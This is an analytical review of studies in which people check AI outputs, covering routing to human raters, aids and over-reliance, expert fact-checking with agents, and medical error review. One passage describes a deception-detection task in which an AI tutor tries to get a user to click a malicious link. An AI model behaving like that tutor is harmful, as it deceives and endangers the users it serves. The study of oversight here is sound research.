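Routing reached 91.3% accuracy when the raters had search results and quotes, compared with 89.3% when they were unaided and 87.7% for the AI alone. Teams of people and CriticGPT had shown no such gain in the share of severe problems they covered. The two-point gain over routing to unaided raters amounts to about 38 sentences, with a reported p-value of 0.001.

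However, the two routing figures come from different rounds. The 89.3% uses ratings from the first round. The second round had too few ratings per sentence for a useful majority vote, so the researchers ran an additional round with quotes, which produced the 91.3%. Anyone who had taken part before could join this additional round, so many of its raters may have had practice, whereas the first-round raters were doing the task for the first time.

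The last round allows a fairer comparison, because its groups drew on the same pool and started at the same time.

| Round | What raters saw | Ratings per sentence | Accuracy with routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing extra | 5.5 | 89.3% |
| Additional | Search results and quotes | 6.4 | 91.3% |
| Last | Nothing extra | 3.6 | 90.3% |
| Last | Search results and quotes | 3.6 | 90.5% |
| Last | Quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 3.6 | 89.3% |
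| Last | Quotes, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 3.6 | 88.9% |

With practiced raters on both sides, quotes were worth 0.2 points, or about four sentences out of 1,918.

The pattern is the same for individual accuracy on the 280 hard sentences. Raters with quotes were 75.1% accurate in the additional round, and unaided raters were 74.1% accurate in the last one. Practice could therefore explain most of the apparent benefit of quotes in the headline figure.

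The additional round also had more votes per sentence. If raters are right 75% of the time and make mistakes independently, a majority of three is right 84% of the time and a majority of five is right 90% of the time. On 280 sentences, that difference would raise the whole system's accuracy by about 0.8 points. Real raters share some of their mistakes, so the true effect is smaller, but it could explain much of the gap between 91.3% and 90.3%.

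The other concern is that Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it gave nearly the highest accuracy on these same 1,918 sentences. They acknowledge that they had no separate data for choosing it. This makes the gain from routing look somewhat larger than it would be on new sentences. The gain is probably real, since a range of thresholds beat the AI alone and 62% worked again in the last round with new ratings. But every round used the same sentences and AI verdicts, so only a test on new sentences would establish how much routing gains.

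Routing the doubtful sentences to people improved accuracy by about two points in more than one round. Quotes seem to have helped inexperienced raters but did little for experienced ones.

### As the raters got better

Unaided raters' accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice. Part of the rise may be due to who returned, because raters were not assigned to return, and those who were good at the task or enjoyed it may have been more likely to do so. Either way, the last round had better raters, so it is a useful test of whether the aids still worked.

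Quotes made no significant difference to raters' accuracy. Showing raters everything the checker produced, including its verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate. They were 70.0% accurate on the 280 sentences, compared with 74.1% for unaided raters (p = 0.004). Raters who saw everything except the confidence score were not significantly less accurate than unaided raters.

In the second round, unaided accuracy on these sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1%, while accuracy with the fullest aid rose only from about 69% to 70.0%. The aid had looked mildly helpful in the first round only because the unaided raters were not very accurate. Raters who rely on a verdict that is right 60% of the time will not do much better as their own skill improves, because they aren't using that skill.

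This makes it harder to interpret studies that test each rater only once, as most experiments on aids have so far. A company's regular raters do the task for months, so they may be more like the participants in the last round than like newcomers from Prolific. An aid that helped in a one-hour trial could become useless or harmful with daily use. Jain and colleagues suggest building aids that teach raters instead, but they did not test one.

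Gemini 1.5 Pro is also several generations old, and a current model with a search tool would make fewer mistakes on these sentences. People could then improve on its judgments only where it was still wrong, on sentences that would be fewer and presumably harder, as in Agarwal and colleagues' estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A follow-up on nine datasets

Members of the DeepMind team have since left to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit that plans to combine people and AI to judge AI behavior better. It started with an $11 million grant, and its founders argue that people will have strengths that complement AI's for many years. Jain also led a follow-up on a wider range of tasks, and its results show that the plan will take a lot of work.

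Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected 1,886 questions from nine datasets covering factual search, general knowledge, long stories, hard science and the detection of deceptive AI behavior. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. More than 420 people recruited through Prolific answered the questions themselves rather than rating someone else's answers, so the task differs somewhat from judging factual accuracy. The "unaided" participants could use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely exclusively on AI.

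This time the researchers chose the routing thresholds using 40% of the data and tested them on the other 60%. They left out one dataset of factual questions because the AI got 98.3% of it right. On the remaining test questions, the AI was 68.9% accurate, the participants' majority vote was 49.9% accurate, and the best routing method was 69.3% accurate.

A gain of 0.4 points is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers estimated that the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Perfect routing would have reached 77.8%, because the majority was right and the AI was wrong on 85 of the 952 test questions. But the AI was about as confident on many of these questions as on the ones it got right, and routing sent only 9 of the 85 to people. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong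 ones.

Routing worked best on the factual-search questions, which were the closest to the DeepMind task. Accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.3%, almost the same gain as in the earlier study, but this was only three more correct answers out of 180. The AI and the participants also failed on different kinds of question. People did better on some that needed a single look-up, such as which of the films Catherine Deneuve produced is the oldest. The AI did better when one fact was needed to find the next, such as who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born. Xu and colleagues suggest routing questions by the number of steps they need, which may be a better signal than confidence.

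### Showing the two likeliest answers

Xu and colleagues tested an aid that resembles a short debate, using the questions on which the AI was least confident. Participants saw the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a brief explanation. On 122 test questions, this raised individual participants' accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%.

| Individual accuracy | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
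|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two likeliest answers shown | 60.9% | 24.6% |

The gain was significant when the AI was right, but the smaller gain when it was wrong was not. Participants were only a little more likely to adopt one of the AI's suggestions when its main answer was right (77% of the time) than when it was wrong (61%).

Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the DeepMind study's definition, because participants did no worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. The 61% also overstates how often they were misled. In those cases, 22% of the people who adopted a suggestion ended up with the right answer, presumably because the AI's second suggestion was sometimes correct. That leaves about 48% who adopted a wrong answer. Many of them would have been wrong anyway, since unaided people were wrong 81% of the time on these questions.

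On factual questions the aid looks worse, though there were only 20 of them in the test.

| Accuracy on 20 factual-search questions | Individuals | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | – | 30% |
| Unaided | 31.7% | 45% |
| Two likeliest answers shown | 36.7% | 30% |
| Question split into subtasks | 49.2% | 55% |

Showing raters two suggested answers made individuals slightly more accurate but made their majority vote less accurate. Taking a majority vote raised accuracy by 13 points among unaided raters but didn't help those who had seen the same two suggestions, presumably because they tended to make the same mistakes. With so few questions this could be chance, but it would be expected when raters share an aid, and it would not have shown up in a study that reported only individual accuracy.

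A closer look at all 30 low-confidence factual questions, including those outside the test, supports the same conclusion. On eight questions, both suggestions were wrong and most raters with assistance answered incorrectly, although most without it had answered correctly. The majority answer improved through adopting a correct suggestion on only one question.

In the second aid, GPT-5-mini split a question into subtasks, answered each one and stated its confidence. Participants had to supply their own answer wherever that confidence was below 80%, and the model then combined all the answers into a final one. Participants could see the model's proposed answers to the subtasks, but not an answer to the whole question.

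Splitting a question into subtasks suits factual questions that chain several facts together. The question about Nancy Pelosi, for example, would become one search for a birth year and another for an election result. The factual questions had about five subtasks on average, and nearly half of these went to people, a larger share than in any other dataset. The majority vote of people with subtasks reached 55% accuracy, compared with 45% for unaided people and 30% for the AI. The gain over unaided people amounts to only two questions, so it is promising but not conclusive. The 17-point gain for individuals is more encouraging, but it comes from the same 20 questions.

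On other tasks, splitting questions into subtasks made accuracy much worse. It fell from 50% to 8% on graduate-level science questions, and to zero on the deception tasks, because the subtasks left out what participants were supposed to judge. In one conversation about gardening, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided this task into ten subtasks about weeds, groundcover plants and keeping cats away, and none of them involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

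## Experts who check an agent's verdict against their own

Crowd workers may follow a model's verdict because they know little about the subject, but specialists can check it against their own knowledge. In two studies from 2026, specialists reviewed a model's findings. In *DeepFact*, PhD-level researchers labeled claims alone and then reconsidered them three times, each time with the verdicts and reasons of a stronger AI agent. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had doctors and fact-checkers review possible errors in chatbots' medical answers, including many errors that only GPT-5 had flagged.

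### How the test claims were made

The claims in *DeepFact* came from deep research reports, which are long, cited documents that AI agents write after searching the web. Each expert proposed six research questions on topics where they had published as first author. They then picked the three reports they felt most confident checking, one from each of three AI systems. The main test set covers 15 reports, which implies that there were only five experts. Their fields were control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management.

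A claim was a whole sentence, and experts were supposed to label it "supported" only if every part of it was. Among the 621 claims, the researchers hid 143 whose correct label they already knew. They made 120 of these by planting an error in a real sentence from a report:

- They swapped two citations, so that each paper got credit for the other's finding about antibiotic resistance in soil.
- They changed "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300.
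- They turned persistence from one of several factors behind language learners' listening scores into the "primary factor".

The other 23 claims were true. For these, the researchers chose narrow claims with a citation, had a model check that the cited source supported them, and then checked again themselves. About a month after the experts finished, the researchers showed them the test claims and explained how the claims were made. The experts agreed with 99.3% of the labels.

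Only one expert labeled each report. In a pilot, the researchers found that a second annotator from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

### Four rounds

In the first round, the experts worked without an agent. In each later round, they reviewed claims on which an agent disagreed with the current label. They read the agent's verdict and reasons, and changed the label only if they found the agent's case stronger. They knew that both they and the agent could be wrong, but they didn't know how good the agent was.

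| Round | Agent | Accuracy on test claims | Claims needing work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | about 86% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

SmolAgents is a general-purpose agent that can search the web. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own fact-checker, reads the whole report for context, looks for relevant documents, and generates follow-up questions about details that a summary might leave out.

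The project took more than 400 expert-hours, but the researchers give each round's time only as a share. If these four rounds had taken exactly 400 hours in total, they would have taken about 262, 84, 31 and 23 hours. These figures are rough because the project's total also includes work by in-house annotators. Whatever the total, a claim took a little over half as long in the first review as in round 0, and about 30% as long in each of the last two.

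Reviewing fewer disagreements would have saved more time. The researchers recalculated the results as if experts had reviewed only a random 75% of the disagreements in each round. Final accuracy was 89.5%, almost as high as when experts reviewed all of them. It fell to 76.2% when they reviewed only 25%.

### What happened in the first review

The researchers recorded whether the expert was right before and after the first review, and whether the agent was right. The claim counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

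| Expert before | Agent | Expert after | Share of test claims | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% | 4 |
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |

These counts give the two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues proposed, though the study's researchers don't calculate them. The expert switched in 32 of the 40 cases (80%) where they started wrong and the agent was right, and kept their verdict in 19 of the 23 cases (83%) where they started right and the agent was wrong. Both figures are higher than those for the people who sorted hotel reviews with an AI's advice.

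The experts were also more accurate than the agent after the review. They had 115 of the 143 test claims right (80.4%), while the agent had 104 right (72.7%). They would have been less accurate if they had copied every one of the agent's verdicts.

On the 39 claims where the agent was wrong, the experts' accuracy fell from 59% to 49%, a loss of four claims. On the 104 claims where the agent was right, their accuracy rose from 62% to 92%. At these rates, reviewing the agent's verdicts would raise overall accuracy as long as the agent was right more than about 25% of the time. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 53% for crowd workers who saw quotes, reasoning and verdicts in the Google DeepMind study, although that study compared separate groups instead of the same people before and after.

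Experts corrected none of their labels on the 16 claims that both they and the agent got wrong, because they were asked to reconsider a label only when the agent disagreed with it. For the same reason, no expert abandoned a correct label that the agent shared. An expert would reconsider a shared mistake only if a later agent disagreed with it, so catching these mistakes required the agents to keep improving, or at least to make different mistakes.

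### Other reasons for the higher scores

The rise from 60.8% to 90.9% is too large to be due to chance, but the agents may not have caused all of it. No group of experts rechecked their verdicts without an agent, and people catch some of their own mistakes when they return to a difficult claim. These experts returned up to three times to reports they knew increasingly well. They also knew from the start that there were hidden test claims and that their full pay depended on doing well on them, so this can't by itself explain the rise, but it probably made them more careful than ordinary raters.

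The mix of test claims is a bigger problem. Since 120 of the 143 claims were false, an expert who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, more than the experts scored after the first review. Reading an agent's objections could have raised their scores just by making them more suspicious.

The accuracy figures put limits on how many false claims the experts caught, although they don't separate errors caught from false alarms. In round 0, the experts labeled 87 test claims correctly, so they caught at most 87 of the 120 false ones (73%). In round 3, they labeled 130 correctly. Even if these included all 23 true claims, the experts caught at least 107 false ones (89%). The share of false claims they caught therefore rose by at least 16 percentage points.

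The experts made 13 mistakes in the last round, which had only 23 true test claims, so their false-alarm rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 57%. Suspicion alone doesn't explain their final score, because rejecting every claim would have produced 23 mistakes. But false alarms would matter more in ordinary use, because only 27% of the claims without a planted error were unsupported.

A blind check on another dataset gives some evidence that the agent's objections are correct and not merely persuasive. The researchers took 30 claims on which DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the labels in ExpertQA, a collection of AI answers rated by experts. New annotators, who saw neither the old label nor the agent's verdict, agreed with the agent on 28 of them. But the annotators could use AI tools, so they may have made some of the same mistakes as the agent.

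It is also unclear how much the review depended on human experts. When the researchers had the three agents review each other's verdicts, every pairing was more accurate than the reviewed agent alone. A strong agent reviewing a weak one did about as well as the reverse, which suggests the available evidence mattered more than the reviewer's skill.

The finished labels also give DeepFact-Eval an advantage over other fact-checkers, because two versions of it helped revise them and some of its mistakes may now count as correct answers. It scored 83.4% on these labels with GPT-4.1, and the best rival scored 69.1%. The researchers acknowledge that repeated updates can tune the labels to an agent's style, and they plan to have experts recheck the labels when more than 5% have changed.

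### Deciding before seeing the advice

Experts who label a claim before seeing the agent's verdict will know there is a mistake to look for if the two conflict. Experts who see the verdict first may never form a separate opinion, and are then likely to anchor on the agent's. This may be why the experts in *DeepFact* resisted most of the wrong verdicts, but the study had no comparison group that saw the agent's verdict first.

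In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to look at photos of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

| When the AI was wrong | Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | Picked the right ingredient |
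|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Decide first, wait or click | 48% | 27% |

The extra step reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse than they would have without the AI. The three kinds of extra step did not differ significantly, so deciding first may work no better than a pause. Overall, people picked the right ingredient about as often with an extra step (57%) as without one (56%), which implies that the step lowered their accuracy by about five points when the AI was right. The step was more helpful to people who enjoy demanding thinking. People also thought the systems with an extra step were more complex.

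In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues had people judge legal cases either before or after seeing an AI assessment. When the assessment was wrong, those who judged before seeing it did better, but they had judged without any AI help. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether people who have judged a case for themselves will stick to a good judgment once the AI contradicts it.

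Deciding first can also make people use good advice more. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two classic puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer. People who were allowed, but not required, to answer before consulting ChatGPT got 66.7% right, compared with 48.8% for those who had ChatGPT from the start and 33% for those without it. They also asked ChatGPT about twice as many questions as the group that had it from the start. But ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so the experiment can't show whether a first attempt protects people from bad advice.

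In an online shopping experiment with 278 participants, *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that AI summaries of customer reviews influenced people more when they read the summary before the reviews. By analogy, a model's explanation may influence raters less if they read the sources first.

The evidence from doctors is mixed. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to see a customized GPT-4's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw it first scored 85% and those who decided first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But those who saw it first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so the doctors had few bad suggestions to reject and were likely to lose more accuracy by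 keeping their own answers.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI, in turn, seemed to anchor on any answer a doctor pasted in, even though it had been instructed to analyze the case independently before considering the doctor's view. A developer who wants two independent opinions therefore has to hide the rater's answer from the model too.

### A trial with a control group

Unlike *DeepFact*, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) had a control group. In the trial, 97 clinicians diagnosed difficult written cases of kidney disease. One group worked alone, while the other gave a diagnosis, saw GPT-5's suggestion, and could then revise their answer. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the clinician's top three.

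| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 37.2% |
| Clinicians with AI, first answer | 25.4% |
| Clinicians with AI, final answer | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

The gain from the AI is 20 points when measured against the control group, but would be 32 in a before-and-after comparison like the one in *DeepFact*. The clinicians in the AI group may have put less effort into their first answers because they knew help was coming, or the groups may have differed by chance. If the clinicians did put in less effort, asking raters to answer first won't produce much independent thought unless their first answer also counts.

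When GPT-5 was right, clinicians corrected their own wrong first answers in 85 of 178 cases (48%), compared with 80% for the experts reviewing research claims. Only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion, but this probably overstates how well the clinicians resisted wrong suggestions. The whole AI group had about 69 initially correct answers, so the figure probably includes cases where GPT-5 was right. The clinicians' main problem was relying on GPT-5 too little, and they finished almost 20 points below it.

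### Medical errors that annotators missed

Cecil and Freedman studied 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Some of the answers came from small open models, and the researchers had asked GPT-4.1 to insert a factual error into others, so the error rate is weak evidence of how often current chatbots make mistakes. A first group of 20 annotators, including medical experts, medical students and AI researchers, checked each answer section by section, where a section was usually a paragraph or a list item.

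Only 6 of 1,741 sections contained an error according to every annotator who checked them. GPT-5 then looked for errors in the same sections. The researchers selected 834 sections for review, mostly because the annotators had disagreed (402) or because GPT-5 had reported an error that no annotator had (389).

General practitioners and people with tested fact-checking skills then separately reviewed all 834 sections. Both groups gave an initial opinion before reading the comments from the annotators and GPT-5. The doctors answered from their own knowledge and the comments, while the fact-checkers also had to look for a trustworthy source.

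| | Doctors | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Sections with an error | 692 | 596 |
| Sections without an error | 120 | 172 |
| Reviewers split | 22 | 66 |
| Of 592 sections GPT-5 flagged, no error found | 62 | 78 |
| Errors GPT-5 missed | 173 | 115 |
| Error detection rate, individual first annotators | 21% | 20% |
| Error detection rate, GPT-5 | 71% | 80% |

Individual annotators missed about four in five of the errors that reviewers later accepted. GPT-5's list added many of these errors. The doctors would have accepted about 327 of the 389 errors that only GPT-5 reported, even if every section they cleared was one that only GPT-5 had flagged. On the same assumption, the fact-checkers would have accepted about 311. Between 10% and 13% of the sections GPT-5 flagged were false alarms.

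GPT-5's detection rate is inflated because reviewers examined everything it found but not the errors that everyone had missed. In new runs that the reviewers hadn't examined, GPT-5 detected about 67% of the errors according to the doctors' labels and 74% according to the fact-checkers'. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 59% and 65%. Both models still did far better than a single annotator.

Medical training didn't help the first annotators. Measured against the doctors' labels, the medical experts among them detected 12% of the errors, the students 22% and the AI researchers 37%. The groups checked different sections, so the comparison is rough. But the students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the medical experts could rely on memory.

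A useful aid can look useless when the gold labels are poor. If Cecil and Freedman had accepted only the labels that all the first annotators agreed on, just 2% of the errors GPT-5 reported would have counted as real, and they would have concluded that it raised far too many false alarms.

They also tried the method on MedExpert, an existing dataset of medical answers with expert labels. Doctors reviewed 65 sections that GPT-5 had flagged but the original experts had not, and found errors in 51 (78%). Some of these errors were trivial or outside what the original experts had meant to check, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis.

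### What the comments did to the doctors' judgments

The doctors initially found an error in 65% of cases, and in another 20% after reading the comments. In one case, a chatbot had listed ulcerative colitis as a cause of greasy stools. A doctor saw no error until reading GPT-5's comment that the disease is limited to the colon and doesn't usually cause them. The doctor then wrote, "I was initially wrong".

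We can't treat the whole 20% as errors that doctors confirmed. On the form, doctors who had initially seen no error or said they needed to do research had to judge the section "assuming the comments are correct". A false comment could therefore be counted as a confirmed error without anyone checking it. Cecil and Freedman recognize that a convincing but wrong comment could mislead reviewers.

The effect is clearest in the sections that reviewers couldn't judge from memory. Doctors said they needed research for 12% of their judgments, and after reading the comments they declared an error in all but two of these cases. Fact-checkers said they needed research for 35% of theirs, then looked for evidence and found the section correct in about a quarter of these cases. If the doctors had looked for evidence too, some of the errors they confirmed would probably have turned out to be false alarms.

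This may be one reason doctors found more errors than fact-checkers did. Clinical experience may also help doctors notice mistakes that are hard to look up. The two groups gave the same verdict 73% of the time. In 18% of comparisons only the doctor found an error, and in 9% only the fact-checker did.

Reviewers of the same kind also disagreed with each other. When two of them checked the same section, doctors agreed 81% of the time and fact-checkers 67%. But the doctors said "error" so often that their agreement was close to zero after correcting for chance.

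A fact-checker looking for evidence may mistake the absence of a source for proof that a claim is false. In one case, a chatbot said that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a disease spread by ticks, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness in teenagers. An annotator objected that it wasn't known to cause long-term fatigue. The fact-checker found no support for the chatbot's claim and called it a fabrication, but the doctor read the same objection and still judged the claim correct.
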